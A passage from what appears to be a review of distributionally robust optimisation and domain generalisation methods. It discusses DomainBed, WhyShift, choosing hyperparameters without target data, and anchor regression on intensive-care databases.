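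Namkoong's explanation is that researchers choose uncertainty sets mostly for mathematical convenience. He found that the worst-case distributions DRO constructed from Californian data did not match the data of real states. He suggests starting from observed shifts instead. For a shift from younger to older people, for example, the adversary could be allowed to change only the inputs that differ most between age groups. For the shift from Nebraska to Louisiana, where the relation between income and insurance coverage changed most, it could be allowed to change insurance coverage together with a few inputs. Accuracy varied a lot with the inputs selected, so a more specific set gives the developer another important choice to make. In the Louisiana example, the evidence for that choice came from the target state's data.

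### Image benchmarks and DomainBed

Liu and colleagues expect less Y|X-shift in images and text. People usually label a picture by looking at it, so the input contains most of the information that determines the label. A sketch of a dog, for example, has the same label as a photograph of one. They treat noisy labelling as the main exception. Medical images are less clear-cut, because hospitals can grade the same scan differently.

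One of Cai and colleagues' experiments supports this expectation. They applied DISDE to a network that classifies land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. They used the features from the network's penultimate layer instead of the raw pixels. ERM lost 7.4 points of accuracy. The change in the distribution of features accounted for practically all of this loss, and the change in labels given features accounted for −0.04 points.

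DANN is a domain adaptation method that learns features whose distribution looks the same in the training data and in unlabelled target data. In the same analysis, DANN cut the loss from feature shift to 1.7 points, as intended. But the loss from a changed relation between features and labels rose to 5.3 points, and accuracy on the target was no better than with ERM. Making the two sets of features look alike had apparently brought together images that should have had different labels. A method can therefore create a Y|X-shift in its own features even when the original data has almost none.

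The best-known comparison on images is DomainBed, from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. It tested nine algorithms on seven data sets with three ways of choosing hyperparameters. No method, including group DRO and IRM, reliably beat carefully tuned ERM. V-REx also did no better than ERM on DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST when Krueger and colleagues chose settings without target data.

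If covariate shift dominates in these collections, this result is less surprising. A large network that can represent the right relation between inputs and labels everywhere gains little from a worst-case objective, as Ge and colleagues' analysis of well-specified models implies. There is often a lot to gain on tabular data, because the relation itself changes, but a standard uncertainty set is unlikely to contain the change that occurs.

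### Choosing settings without target data

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* also argues that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a strategy for model selection. Most of the methods have a parameter that controls caution, such as the radius of a ball or the γ of anchor regression, and usually one value gives ordinary training. The developer can choose the parameter's value in three main ways.

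- Holding out some examples from each training domain is simple, but these examples contain no new shift. In large samples, they favour the setting closest to ERM, since ERM aims for exactly the average loss that this test measures.
- Holding out one training domain at a time creates a real shift, although only of the size and kind that already separates the training domains.
- Testing on the target measures the right thing, but a developer with labelled target data is no longer doing domain generalisation.

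Published results can depend heavily on which of these the researchers used, as they did for IRM and V-REx on Colored MNIST.

WhyShift finds the same dependence in real data. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues compared three rules for choosing a model using only Californian data: highest average accuracy, smallest gap between subgroups, and highest accuracy in the worst subgroup. The three rules gave similar results, but choosing by accuracy on Puerto Rican data substantially improved both DRO and tree ensembles. In a separate experiment, adding 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to 20,000 from California in training also helped, and it helped more when all 250 came from the group whose relation between inputs and income had changed most.

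*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares DRO with another robust method and finds that there is no principled way to set the two methods' parameters comparably from training data alone. Its analysis therefore assumes that the developer has partial information about the shift.

Other researchers try to build a substitute for the missing target. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) orders each group's examples along a single line according to their features and divides them into fifths. It holds out the top and bottom fifths in turn and keeps the radius with the highest accuracy for minority groups. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* searches for splits of the training data whose summary properties differ as much as possible. Such tests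 can rule out a model that fails under mild shifts, but they share a weakness with leave-one-domain-out validation, because splitting Californian data cannot show how incomes are determined in Puerto Rico.

### Anchor regression in intensive care

In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) applied anchor regression to medical prediction. They believe theirs is the largest study of a causality-inspired method in that field. They combined nine databases from America, Europe and China, with 400,000 patients and 10 million observations. The tasks were to predict circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and future blood levels of lactate and creatinine, which relate to these conditions.

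The researchers tested on each of six core databases in turn, training on the other five. They set aside three more in advance as especially different: a Chinese children's hospital, a Chinese database of patients with suspected infections, and a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records. Models for these three were trained on all six core databases. The anchor was the database, so a higher γ penalised models more heavily when their average error differed between databases. Besides linear anchor regression, the researchers tested a version with boosted trees, which has no comparable theoretical guarantee.

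For creatinine, the boosted version lowered the mean squared error by about 1% on four of the nine targets and by about 3% on the children's hospital. The linear version improved by 1% to 3% on three targets, including the children's hospital. Some targets did not benefit. Many domain generalisation methods had shown little benefit over simple baselines in earlier intensive care research, so even an inconsistent gain was unusual.

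To judge whether such small percentages matter, Londschien and colleagues asked how many patients from the target hospital a developer would need to train an equally good model from scratch. The benefit of the best γ looks considerably larger on this scale, because for several targets, matching the anchor model took around twice as many local patients as matching the model without the anchor penalty. For the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the anchor model, which was trained on the records of several hundred thousand mostly adult patients elsewhere.

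These gains use the best γ for each target, which a developer would not know. Leaving out one core database at a time usually selected a γ between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider reasonable for another core database but too low for the three unusual ones. Choosing γ by the worst database instead of the average doesn't solve the problem, because the databases differ much more in how hard their patients are to predict than in how much the anchor penalty helps. Regret is meant to address this noisy-domain problem.

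The developer also cannot set γ from a belief about the size of future shifts alone, although the theory suggests this. In the linear models, making the ordinary penalty on the coefficients ten times stronger lowered the best γ by a factor of about ten. However, the method was less sensitive to the choice of anchor than its theory implies. It still improved some predictions when the anchor was the patient's diagnosis codes. Staff usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so they violate the assumption that no other variable in the model influences the anchor.

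The study also estimates when outside data stop being useful. The best approach is to use the outside model unchanged when there are very few local patients, adjust it to the local data when there are more, and ignore the outside data when there are many. For five of the core databases, the outside data were as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they added nothing once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own.

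### Larger data sets and pre-trained models

Many of the older rankings come from models trained on one modest data set. Developers today can often start from a model trained on far more data, which may matter more than the training objective. Namkoong says that in image recognition, larger training sets have improved robustness and algorithmic changes have not. He adds that cost still limits data collection, so developers need to know which data to collect.

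Intensive-care data allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. Londschien and colleagues describe a 2025 foundation model by Burger and colleagues, trained on a large collection of such data. To match its performance at a new hospital, a model trained only on local data would need several thousand patients, similar to the number needed to match the much simpler anchor models. Burger and colleagues also found that quadrupling the outside data improved performance about as much as doubling the local data. The similar patient numbers are only indirect evidence of how the objectives compare, because neither study trained the same large model both with and without an anchor penalty.

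Newer tabular and medical studies therefore support the older finding that changing the objective rarely produces a consistent gain over a strong baseline, with anchor regression as a partial exception. The ranking of individual methods has varied too much to carry over to new data or new models. Pre-training also does not solve the problem of missing variables. For example, a larger model of Californian incomes still could not distinguish Puerto Ricans who speak English from those who do not if the data did not record it.

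### Do these benchmarks test the guarantee?

A defender of DRO can reply that most comparisons report average accuracy over a few held-out domains, whereas DRO limits the risk in the worst distribution of a set. Average accuracy is close to what ERM optimises, and four or six domains are unlikely to include a rare bad one. In Eastwood and colleagues' experiments with wildlife cameras, moving from ERM to the most cautious quantile objective lowered the loss on the worst of 48 cameras far more than the median loss. An average over a handful of cameras could easily have missed the larger gain.

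The reply is fair, but DRO has not consistently done better on the worst domain either. Group DRO did worse than ERM even on the worst-performing camera. Namkoong compared DRO models by their accuracy in the worst-performing US state and also found them unreliable.

A second reply is that a benchmark may contain none of the shifts that a method covers. In WhyShift, the groups for group DRO were men and women in the census tasks and hours of the day in the traffic tasks. With these groups, group DRO protects against a change in the proportion of men and women within California, but there is no reason to expect it to help in Puerto Rico, where the relation between education and income changes for both. A fairer test would use several states as the training groups. Group DRO's large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA came from tests with a shift it does cover, since the test groups are the training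 groups in different proportions.

Some benchmarks have too little shift to reveal a benefit from robust methods. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in popular tabular data sets, including Adult and COMPAS, and tested them on the smallest. They measured relative regret, which is the model's error rate on the target group divided by the lowest achievable error rate, minus 1. If the model errs on 12% of people and the best possible model errs on 10%, the relative regret is 20%. It was small on all five data sets they checked, so even a perfect method for concept shift could have improved little on ordinary training.

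This second reply defends the theorems better than the methods, because if real targets regularly fall outside the sets that researchers use, the guarantees remain true but don't cover those targets. Namkoong's analysis of the KL ball suggests that the sets are partly right at best. He trained tree models on the worst-case distribution that KL-DRO had constructed for the insurance task. Accuracy in the worst of 50 target states improved, but overall accuracy across the states fell sharply.
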